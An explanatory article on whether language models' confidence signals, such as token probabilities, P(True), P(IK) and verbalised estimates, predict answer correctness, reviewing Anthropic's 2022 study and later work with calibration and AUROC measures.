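# Does a language model's confidence predict whether its answer is correct?

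## How a model's confidence is read and compared with correctness

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Some of its answers to questions are wrong but read as fluently as the right ones. A confidence value is a number attached to an answer that should help users judge whether the answer is right. If the values are good, a user could accept the high-confidence answers and check the others or pass them to an expert. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) have this use in mind in *Just Ask for Calibration*.

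Researchers can measure a model's confidence in two ways. If they have access to the probabilities the model computes for each piece of text it writes, they can turn these into a confidence value. They can also ask the model to write down how likely its answer is to be right. Either number can fail to predict correctness, because the probabilities are for pieces of text rather than for the truth of the answer, and the written estimate is itself generated text. Experiments are needed to find out how well each number predicts correctness, and the result depends partly on what counts as predicting it.

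### Next-token probabilities

Models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters. Given the text so far, $x$, the model computes a score $L(y;x)$, called a logit, for every token $y$ in its vocabulary $V$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, write it as

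$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(L(y;x))}{\sum_{z \in V}\exp(L(z;x))}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

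The meaning of these probabilities depends on the model's training. A base model is trained only to predict text, which pushes its probabilities towards the frequencies with which tokens follow one another. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions and please users, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the replies that people prefer. Tian and colleagues explain that this reward encourages a model to concentrate probability on the preferred answer instead of matching how often each answer occurs. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) say that base models' probabilities match their success rates reasonably well on multiple-choice questions, and that further training worsens this match even where accuracy improves. Their position paper relies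 on OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report for this point, but it is still reason enough to test whether a result from base models holds for chat models before assuming that it does.

A token score is easiest to compute when the answer is a single letter. Plaut and colleagues find the point in the reply where the model gives its answer letter and record the highest probability at that point, called the maximum softmax probability. If the model assigns "B" a probability of 0.83 and writes "B", the score is 0.83.

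Most answers run to several tokens. The probability of a whole answer of $T$ tokens is then a product, each factor being the probability of one token given everything before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

One measure of a model's confidence in an answer is the product of its token probabilities. If a model answers "George Washington" in two tokens, with probabilities 0.80 and 0.95 (invented numbers), the product is 0.76. The product shrinks as answers get longer, whether or not they are correct, so ten tokens at 0.95 each give only 0.60. The usual remedy is to take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.87 for "George Washington" and 0.95 for the ten-token answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) use this length-normalised version and stress that its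 value also depends on the prompt before the answer.

Taking a root does not correct for differences in wording, though. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, points out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer in different words. The model divides its probability among all such variants, so a low token score may reflect uncertainty about the fact or only about the phrasing. Lettered options remove this ambiguity because the model answers with a single letter.

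Many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities. To work around this, Tian and colleagues asked each question ten times and used the share of the most common answer as its probability. They used another language model to check whether two wordings meant the same thing. This measure differs slightly from a token score because it combines different wordings of the same answer, which a token score counts separately.

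### Four confidence values for one question

Kadavath and colleagues illustrate their prompts with the question "Who was the first president of the United States?" The same question can illustrate all the main confidence signals.

| Signal | What the model receives | What the researcher reads off |
|---|---|---|
| Token score | The question | The probabilities of the tokens in the model's answer, combined into one value |
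| P(True) | The question, the proposed answer "George Washington", and the options (A) True and (B) False | The probability of option (A) |
| P(IK) | The question alone | The output of an added component that has learned to predict whether the model will answer correctly |
| Verbalised confidence | The question, with a request for a best guess and a probability from 0.0 to 1.0 | The number that the model writes, for instance 0.95 |

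P(True) is the probability a model assigns to the token "True" when asked whether a given answer is correct. The answer's phrasing doesn't directly lower this probability, because the phrasing is already in the prompt and the model only has to choose between "True" and "False".

P(IK), short for "probability that I know", applies to a question rather than to a particular answer. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question from the model. If 20 were right, they trained the predictor on 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", so that it would learn a value near two thirds. One of their examples asks which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. For a model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.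 Because P(IK) applies to the question, it can't distinguish right answers from wrong answers to the same question. If a model gets a question right 27 times out of 30, a perfect P(IK) is 0.9 for all 30 answers, including the three wrong ones.

Verbalised confidence can be collected without access to the model's internals, which is much of its appeal. The model generates "0.95" as it does any other text, so the figure need not match the token probabilities of the answer. Tian and colleagues also had models choose among phrases such as "Almost certain" and "Likely" instead of numbers, and converted the phrases to probabilities using a survey of 123 people.

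### Marking the answers

Each of these values is compared with a correctness label, which is 1 if a grading rule counts the answer as right and 0 if it counts it as wrong. The choice of rule can change the label. Suppose the reference answer is "George Washington" and the model writes "Washington". Under exact match, the answer is wrong. Under Kim and Kang's default rule, it is right, because they accept an answer if either string contains the other, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Their rule would also accept the wrong answer "certainly not George Washington".

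Tian and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer was correct. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they used GPT-4 because the cheaper GPT-3.5 disagreed too often with a human evaluator. Plaut and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so they only had to search each reply for the letter or text of an option. If they found neither, they marked the reply wrong and set its confidence to zero. This is defensible, since such a reply does not answer the question, but it ranks those replies below every right answer and so makes confidence look slightly more predictive of correctness than it is. Such replies came mainly from the weaker models.

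Grading errors affect the confidence results. A strict grader that rejects correct answers makes a model look overconfident even when its confidence is justified. Kim and Kang add the rule that the confidence values being compared and the label must all refer to the same answer. A researcher would break this rule by comparing the token score of the reference answer with the label of the model's own answer.

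### ECE, Brier score, AUROC and correlation

Given a confidence $c_i$ and a correctness label $y_i$ for each of $n$ answers, one can measure two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct answers. For example, 70% of the answers with 70% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scale used for confidence.

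The common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin $b$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers $n_b$ in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better. The formula doesn't specify how to divide answers into bins, and researchers do it differently. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Tian and colleagues also describe a version that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. ECE figures from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

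The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and label:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is also better, and a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense prefer the Brier score to ECE in one respect, because a model can bring its ECE close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The Brier score is lowest only when each confidence equals the true probability that the answer is correct.

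For discrimination, most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area has a simpler reading. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, with confidences $c^{+}$ and $c^{-}$:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

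A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Then there is correlation in the strict sense, Pearson's $r$ between the confidence values and the column of zeros and ones. When one of the variables takes only those two values, the formula reduces to

$$r = \frac{\bar{c}_{\text{right}} - \bar{c}_{\text{wrong}}}{s_c}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where the two means are the average confidence in right and in wrong answers, $s_c$ is the standard deviation of all the confidences, and $p$ is the accuracy. Psychologists have long used it on people's confidence in their own judgements. The experiments in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, for example, report it beside the area under the curve, both from the same six-point ratings. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, advise against relying on it, because a general habit of giving high or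 low ratings can change the correlation even when the person's ability to tell right from wrong stays the same. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings and escapes this particular problem. (Accuracy affects the measures too, each in its own way.)

$r$ and AUROC can differ on the same set of answers. Suppose two right answers have confidences of 1.0 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have confidences of 0.5 and 0.1. AUROC is 1 because every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. But $r$ is 0.78, because the points plotting correctness against confidence do not lie on a straight line.

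### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

Two hypothetical models show the difference between calibration and discrimination. Plaut and colleagues describe a model whose confidence is 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe one whose confidence is always 0.7 and which is right 70% of the time. If the first model is also right 70% of the time, the measures come out as follows.

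| Measure | 0.9 when right, 0.8 when wrong | 0.7 every time |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0.31 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pearson's $r$ | 1 | undefined, as confidence never varies |

The constant model has a perfect ECE but a very poor AUROC, and the reverse is true of the 0.9/0.8 model. Their Brier scores are nearly equal because the Brier score combines penalties for poor calibration and poor discrimination in a single number. The ECE of 0.31 also depends on the choice of bins. With five equal-width bins instead of ten, 0.8 and 0.9 fall into the same bin, and the ECE drops to 0.17 without any change in the model.

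The constant model's fault is more serious. Anyone with a few marked answers could correct the 0.9/0.8 model by reading 0.9 as "right" and 0.8 as "wrong". No reinterpretation of the constant model's confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones, because it is the same for every answer.

### Which measure a user needs

A user who wants to treat "80%" as a four-in-five chance of being correct needs a well-calibrated model, and can check this by looking up its ECE. Good calibration also lets the user set a confidence cut-off without first marking any answers as right or wrong. Plaut and colleagues note that if a calibrated model answers only when its confidence exceeds 95%, it will be wrong at most 5% of the time.

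Deciding which answers to check depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Somebody with a hundred answers and time to verify twenty wants the errors to be among the twenty with the lowest confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and withholds answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.71, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers along with the wrong ones. At 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28%, and the share fell below 5% only from 0.95 upwards. The studies the paper reviews mostly report AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. The simulated percentages are a rough guide, because two sets of confidences with the same AUROC can be distributed quite differently,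 but they suggest that a model with an AUROC of 0.8 would have to withhold many right answers to reach a low error rate.

The Brier score suits someone who must choose between two systems on the same questions and wants a single measure that penalizes both poor calibration and poor separation of correct answers from incorrect ones. Pearson's $r$ is harder to use for decisions because it measures how closely a straight line fits the relation between confidence and correctness, and few users need that line.

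Calibration error and area under the curve can also measure how well users' confidence in a model's answers tracks correctness. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence with the model's own on both measures. People generally had the larger calibration error. Matching the style of the model's explanations to its confidence narrowed the gap on both measures.

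Much of the writing on this subject uses "correlation" for any of these things. Fleming and Lau list "confidence-accuracy correlation" as another name for metacognitive sensitivity, their term for discrimination. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* uses "resolution" for a correlation between confidence and performance, and "discrimination" for the difference between average confidence in right and in wrong answers. By that definition, the 0.9/0.8 model's discrimination is only 0.1, even though it ranks its answers perfectly. Plaut and colleagues report actual correlation coefficients, but they calculate them across fourteen models rather than across answers, relating each model's accuracy to its AUROC or its calibration error.

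"AUC" can mean something other than AUROC. In the tables of Tian and colleagues, it is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, the share of questions the model answers at a given confidence cut-off. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that test for common human misconceptions, the sampled answer probabilities gave an AUC of 0.418. This means that accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, was about 42%, whereas an AUROC of 0.418 would be worse than guessing.

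## The 2022 Anthropic study: confidence in answer options and in the model's own answers

The claim that language models "mostly" know what they know comes from a July 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues. They tested how well a model assigns probabilities to answers somebody else wrote and how well it judges an answer it has just produced. A model can be good at the first and still be poor at the second. Users mostly need the model to judge its own answers, and the evidence that it can is weaker.

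The models were four sizes of one family, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic trained each on 850 billion tokens, about a tenth of which were code. Nearly all the results are for base models, apart from one quick test of a chat model.

The researchers used every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks from many contributors, along with MMLU (about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects), TruthfulQA, LogiQA (logic puzzles) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). For questions where the model has to write its own answer, they used five other datasets, discussed below with P(True).

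### Lettered options

Kadavath and colleagues put a letter before each option and had the model answer with the letter alone. In this format, the largest models' probabilities closely matched their success rates on BIG-Bench. The match was also good on LogiQA, which was hard for the models, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions have a popular wrong answer. The match was worse in BIG-Bench's own format, which has no letters and requires the model to write out the whole option.

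Expected calibration error (ECE) fell as models grew, in almost all cases. It was also lower when the prompt included five solved examples (a "five-shot" prompt) than when it included none ("zero-shot"). The charts make the models look slightly better calibrated because they plot the probability of every option, so a model gets credit for putting 1% on an absurd one. The ECE figures count only the option with the highest probability, which is closer to what a user wants to know. "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reports that this makes the error larger.

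Larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated. Across BIG-Bench tasks, however, accuracy and calibration showed no noticeable correlation, even after the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as zero. A model's accuracy in a subject therefore doesn't indicate how well calibrated its probabilities are there. The paper also plots a group of large tasks with fairly bad calibration, so the good average hides some failures.

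*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested calibration in models from several companies, covering the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families and sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The study sampled 50 answers to each of a set of open-ended trivia and mathematics questions and, like Tian and colleagues, took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every case, including models of a billion parameters or fewer. Across models, calibration error was unrelated to accuracy.

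So good calibration is not limited to Anthropic's base models. The improvement with size may be specific to Anthropic's models, or it may result from the lettered format, which small models could have trouble following for reasons unrelated to their knowledge.

Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why a model trained only to predict text would be calibrated. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers to some set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It would predict text better if it shifted some probability away from its favoured answers. Training rewards better prediction, so the model should already have learned to make this shift. They prove that perfect calibration is equivalent to having no such easy improvement left. The explanation relies on the plausible assumption that real training finds all the easy improvements.

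The explanation applies only if the model can predict, before its first word, how its answers will be distributed. This is trivial with lettered options, because the first word is the answer. The condition is not met when a model reasons at length before answering, and base models that did so on mathematics problems were underconfident.

### "None of the above"

Probabilities over a list of options only show how the options compare with each other. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested newer systems, which it calls decision models, on lists with every right answer removed. The models' mean confidence in the option they picked was still between 0.74 and 0.87 on two of the three datasets.

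Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in every question with "none of the above" to test whether a model could tell that each option was wrong on its own. On MMLU, accuracy dropped sharply. Calibration for that option became much worse, and even the largest model chose it too rarely. The researchers were surprised that including twenty solved examples in the prompt did not help.

In their test, "none of the above" is the right answer to some questions and a wrong answer to the rest. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined the two cases separately in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, using 28 models and MMLU questions in which the phrase could sensibly replace an option. Accuracy stayed close to normal when the phrase replaced a wrong option, but fell by 30 to 50% for most models when it replaced the right one. DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest models tested, dropped from 90.8%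 to 65.7%. The loss was smallest in mathematics, probably because a model can work out the answer first and then check whether it is among the options.

For one model, GPT-4o-mini, Tam and colleagues measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen option. It fell by only 0.03 on average when the right answer was no longer among the options, so a user watching it would have had almost no warning that the right answer was missing.

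Preference training on such questions raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was right, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when that option was wrong. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from the model choosing "none of the above" more often.

The 2026 decision models do better when the wrong options are easy to reject. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, they chose "none of the above" in 93 to 100% of lists whose other options came at random from elsewhere in the dataset, but in only 7 to 37% of lists with plausible wrong options from human-rights court cases. The 2022 weakness has shrunk considerably, but it persists when the wrong options are plausible.

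### One temperature for a chat model

The paper's single test of a chat model involves temperature, a number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$P_T(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(L(y;x)/T)}{\sum_{z \in V}\exp(L(z;x)/T)}$$

A temperature of $T=1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures flatten them. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 changes probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 to 0.83 and 0.17, and it lowers a confidence of 0.70 to 0.58.

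Kadavath and colleagues tested a chat model that Anthropic had trained from one of these base models with RLHF. Its calibration looked very poor, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed it on three different evaluations. The same temperature worked on all three, which suggests that RLHF had sharpened the model's probabilities fairly uniformly and left most of the information in them intact.

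Raising the temperature fixes only calibration. On two-option questions, it can't change the order of the confidences, so AUROC stays the same. With more options, the order can shift a little between questions. If RLHF had damaged the model's ability to rank its answers, raising the temperature would not have restored it.

The experiment is also small, and the authors warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no single temperature could correct. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that finding the right temperature typically requires calibration data, meaning questions with known answers.

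Nakkiran and colleagues narrowed down which part of the later training harms calibration. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained further on example replies, and one then also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Only the version with preference training was badly miscalibrated. Plaut and colleagues later tested fourteen chat models.

### P(True) on the model's own answers

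The researchers first asked whether existing answer options were true or false, before testing the models on their own answers. They paired each right option with a randomly chosen wrong one and asked about each separately. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. This method avoids the problem with "none of the above" because the model evaluates one option at a time. The task is also fairly easy, since many of the wrong options are obviously wrong.

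To test the model's confidence in its own answers, the researchers sampled an answer to each question at temperature 1 and inserted it as the "Proposed Answer" in the same True/False prompt. They then compared the resulting P(True) with whether the answer was labeled correct.

A model's own wrong answers are harder for it to identify than wrong answers from other sources. It produced them because it gave them a high probability, so it also tends to rate them as plausible. The researchers checked this by having models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Answers from smaller models were easier for every model to judge, and larger models were better judges.

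Without examples from the dataset in question, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. The researchers call this condition zero-shot, although the prompt contained six fixed examples that they had written by hand. One example gives 28,347 as the product of 33 and 849 and marks it false (the product is 28,017). The researchers used the first prompt they tried and did not tune it.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* suggests that zero-shot P(True) is near 50% because many sampled answers lie close to the boundary between what the model would accept and what it would reject. Another likely reason is that the prompt doesn't indicate how often the model is right on this kind of question. The largest model's P(True) was still noticeably higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so zero-shot P(True) is informative, but it shouldn't be read as the probability that an answer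 is correct.

Two additions improved the model's judgement of its own answers. The first was to show it more of its own attempts. The researchers sampled five answers, listed them as "brainstormed ideas", and asked the model whether one of them was correct. In their example, the model has to judge whether James Monroe was the third president of the United States after seeing a list that contains Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington. Seeing Jefferson on the list makes Monroe easier to reject. The list also shows which answer came up most often, so some of the benefit may come from counting rather than better judgement.

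The other addition was twenty solved examples from the same dataset, placed before the question, each with its list of ideas, its proposed answer and the verdict. This "20-shot" version, with the brainstormed samples, had the best Brier score on every dataset. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) later used P(True) with 20 examples as a baseline and called it "expensive but very strong".

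Kadavath and colleagues drew the examples at random from the test set. The verdicts on twenty examples show roughly how often the model is right on that dataset, and a model could use this to move all its P(True) values to about the right level without getting better at judging individual answers. This explanation fits the results, in which extra examples improved calibration much more than AUROC. Someone with a new kind of question and no marked answers should expect results closer to the zero-shot ones.

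### Results on the five datasets

| Dataset | Task | What the model writes | Effect on P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | A few words | Brainstormed samples helped clearly |
| LAMBADA | Filling a blank in a story passage | One word | Brainstormed samples helped clearly |
| Arithmetic | Generated sums, differences and products | A number | Brainstormed samples helped clearly; zero-shot, almost every answer scored above 0.5 |
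| GSM8K | School mathematics problems in words | Reasoning and a number | Brainstormed samples helped less |
| HumanEval | Writing Python functions that must pass tests | A program | Brainstormed samples helped less |

On the two datasets with long answers, the best prompt also depends on the measure. Twenty examples gave the best Brier score, but the six fixed examples seem to have worked better for selecting a set of answers with high accuracy.

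The researchers kept only answers with P(True) above 0.5. These answers were right far more often than the model's answers overall, and the gap was wider for larger models. They concluded that as models grow, their ability to check answers improves faster than their ability to produce correct ones.

The widening gap is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the gap can grow when the model becomes more accurate, even if its judge gets no better. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the model is right 1% of the time, the accepted answers are right about 4% of the time, a gain of 3 percentage points. If the model is right 40% of the time, the same judge's accepted answers are right 73% of the time, a gain of 33 points. The tests in which models judged each other's answers are better support, because they use AUROC, which does not depend on accuracy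 in this way. AUROC rose with the size of the judge, even when the judge was evaluating its own answers.

The Brier score has a similar problem when accuracy is very low. Small models got nearly everything wrong on arithmetic, GSM8K and HumanEval. A model that is right 2% of the time can give every answer a P(True) of zero and earn an excellent Brier score of 0.02 without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* notes that this makes the larger models look less impressive on these datasets than they are.

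The best-known figure in the paper shows P(True) for right and wrong answers from the 52-billion-parameter model, with twenty examples and brainstormed samples. It pools the five datasets with equal weight. This keeps the large datasets from dominating HumanEval, which is small, but the resulting mix of questions doesn't match what any user asks. Pooling can also create separation between right and wrong answers by itself. Suppose a model were right on most arithmetic problems and wrong on most programs, and gave high P(True) to all the arithmetic and low P(True) to all the programs. The figure would show clear separation even though P(True) didn't predict correctness within either dataset. The paper's charts for individual datasets also show separation, so pooling can't explain all of it.

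The paper plots the AUROCs for P(True) but does not tabulate them, so readers can only estimate the size of the effect on each dataset from the plots. It gives exact figures for P(IK), but those concern questions rather than individual answers.

### Loss and entropy as predictors

In an appendix, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether simpler measures could also predict whether an answer is correct. The simplest measure is the model's loss on its own answer, which is the negative logarithm of each token's probability, averaged over the tokens. This is the length-normalised token score on a different scale, with low loss meaning high confidence. On TriviaQA, correct answers tended to have lower loss. On HumanEval, the model did badly on every problem where its answer had a high loss. They averaged the loss because harder programming problems need longer programs, so a sum would partly have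 measured length.

They also tried entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's answers are. The idea was that a model repeats itself when it knows the answer and varies when it is making things up. For each question $Q$ they sampled 200 answers $A$ and estimated

$$H(A \mid Q) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\bigl[-\log P(A \mid Q)\bigr]$$

On TriviaQA, average entropy was lower on the questions that the model got right, as hoped. On HumanEval, the AUROC fell as models got larger. Larger models solved harder problems, but often with many different correct programs, so high entropy no longer meant that the model didn't know the answer. The AUROC also fell for another version, which put 30 sampled answers into one prompt and measured the average loss over all of them. "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" concludes that entropy is not a robust sign of whether a model knows an answer, especially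 as models grow.

This probably also explains why brainstormed samples helped less with long answers. Two different names usually can't both be the right answer to a trivia question, but five different programs may all be correct, so seeing four of them helps little in judging the fifth.

Researchers have since improved on plain entropy for short answers with semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.826 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA across several models, compared with 0.646 for the loss of the answer. All the methods tested did much worse on a set of medical questions.

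P(True) does not always beat token scores. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) includes a test with smaller models on MMLU, GSM8K, TriviaQA and CoQA, a set of questions about stories. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) and the average entropy of the next-token probabilities both had a better AUROC than P(True) on all four. The MMLU result deserves little weight because the grader could not parse 169 of the 193 answers marked wrong. The other three results fit the 2022 paper's trend with model size, since P(True) adds a step to token scoring in which the model judges an answer, and small models do this poorly.

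Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not distinguish the truth from what people say, and all of these signals share this limit. A base model learns from human writing, including its mistakes, and can repeat a common mistake with high confidence every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, whose questions target such mistakes, and found an AUROC of only 0.58. Wrong answers were slightly more varied than right ones, but many were the same on every try. The good calibration on TruthfulQA in 2022 does not contradict this, because the right answer was among the options given to those models.

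## Predicting success from the question alone, and the loss on new datasets

P(True) can be computed only once there is an answer to evaluate, but P(IK) depends only on the question. That makes P(IK) suitable for a service that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, since the service has to choose before either model answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia and found that it usually did worse on other kinds of question. They also asked whether it reflected a particular model's knowledge or only the difficulty of the question, which researchers were still debating in 2026.

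### How P(IK) is trained

The researchers considered training the model to write a percentage in reply to "With what confidence could you answer this question?" They had hoped that solved examples would help this version with new kinds of question. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they instead added a value head, a small component that turns the model's internal state into a number. The head produces a number at every token, but they trained it only at the last one, after the model has read the whole question. They trained the entire model along with the head.

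Ten solved examples in the prompt kept the 30 sampled answers to each question in the right format, because the grader compared strings. If $k$ of the 30 are right, a prediction $q$ for that question incurs the loss

$$-k\log q-(30-k)\log(1-q)$$

This loss is smallest at $q=k/30$, the share of right answers. A high share does not always mean that the model knows the answer. The AI researcher Owain Evans pointed out to the team that a model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked an integer in that range at random.

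The AUROC requires a single label for each question, so Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as known if more than half of its 30 answers were right. The AUROC of P(IK) is the chance that a known question gets a higher P(IK) than an unknown one. It isn't comparable with an AUROC for P(True), because P(True) ranks answers rather than questions.

### From trivia to four other datasets

The team trained one predictor on TriviaQA alone and another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA and a set of Python functions from GitHub. These are the results for the 52-billion-parameter model.

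| Test dataset | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four datasets | Brier score, trained on four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |

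The trivia-trained predictor ranked questions much worse on three of the new datasets and better on arithmetic. Arithmetic was probably the exception because it is easy to judge a problem's difficulty from the question. "36 plus 32" is clearly easier than a calculation with much larger numbers, whereas it is rarely clear from a trivia question how obscure the answer is. The higher AUROC on arithmetic may therefore reflect a wider spread of difficulty in the test set rather than an improvement in the predictor.

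Training on four datasets helped on all five test sets, but only GSM8K differed from the kinds of questions used in training. Its AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752, which suggests that varied training data helps with unfamiliar questions, although arithmetic, one of the training datasets, is similar to GSM8K. The GSM8K Brier scores are less informative because the model failed most of those problems. The extra training also shifted the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident on GSM8K.

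### Wrong values and wrong order

The predictor trained on trivia had a Brier score of 0.431 on LAMBADA, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 0.5. It gave low probabilities to nearly all the passages, including those where the model could fill in the blank.

Suppose P(IK) is 0.2 for every question and the model knows the answers to 65% of them. The Brier score is 0.43, close to LAMBADA's. Raising every value to 0.65 lowers the score to 0.23 but leaves the AUROC at 0.5. On LAMBADA, the P(IK) values were at the wrong level and also ordered the questions poorly. Correcting the level would have left the AUROC at 0.606.

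On arithmetic problems, the predictor trained on trivia ranked the problems almost as well as the one trained on arithmetic, but its Brier score was more than four times as high. Most of that difference probably came from probabilities that were generally too high or too low, rather than from poor ranking.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found much the same with a predictor that sees the answer as well as the question. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on eight models' MMLU answers, each marked right or wrong, and then tested it on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA. It separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself (AUROC 0.896 against 0.895), but it was less well calibrated (ECE 0.105 against 0.023). Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data cut the ECE to 0.031 and left the AUROC unchanged.

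### Probes trained on trivia

Fine-tuning a whole model is expensive, and most later work uses a linear probe. This leaves the model unchanged and fits a simple classifier to its activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it reads the question. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used about the simplest probe possible. They averaged the activations $h$ at the last token over the questions that a model got right, giving $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and over those it got wrong, giving $\mu_{\text{false}}$. The difference $w=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}$ is a direction, and a new question's score is its position along it:

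$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad \mu=\tfrac12(\mu_{\text{true}}+\mu_{\text{false}})$$

They trained the probe on TriviaQA for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a classifier on embeddings of the question text, which are lists of numbers computed by a separate OpenAI model. The classifier doesn't use the activations of the model whose success it predicts.

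| Test dataset | Task | AUROC of the probe, six models | AUROC of the text classifier, six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Cities | Country of a given city | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Notable people | Year of birth | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Arithmetic | Sums such as 5 plus 2 | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| Medals | Country that won an Olympic event | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
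| GSM8K | Mathematics problems in words | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

AUROC doesn't always fall on a new dataset. Five of the six models had a higher AUROC on simple arithmetic than on TriviaQA, as the Anthropic model had in 2022, and five of the six also had a higher AUROC on cities than on TriviaQA. On GSM8K, though, every model's AUROC was close to chance, and more trivia data didn't help.

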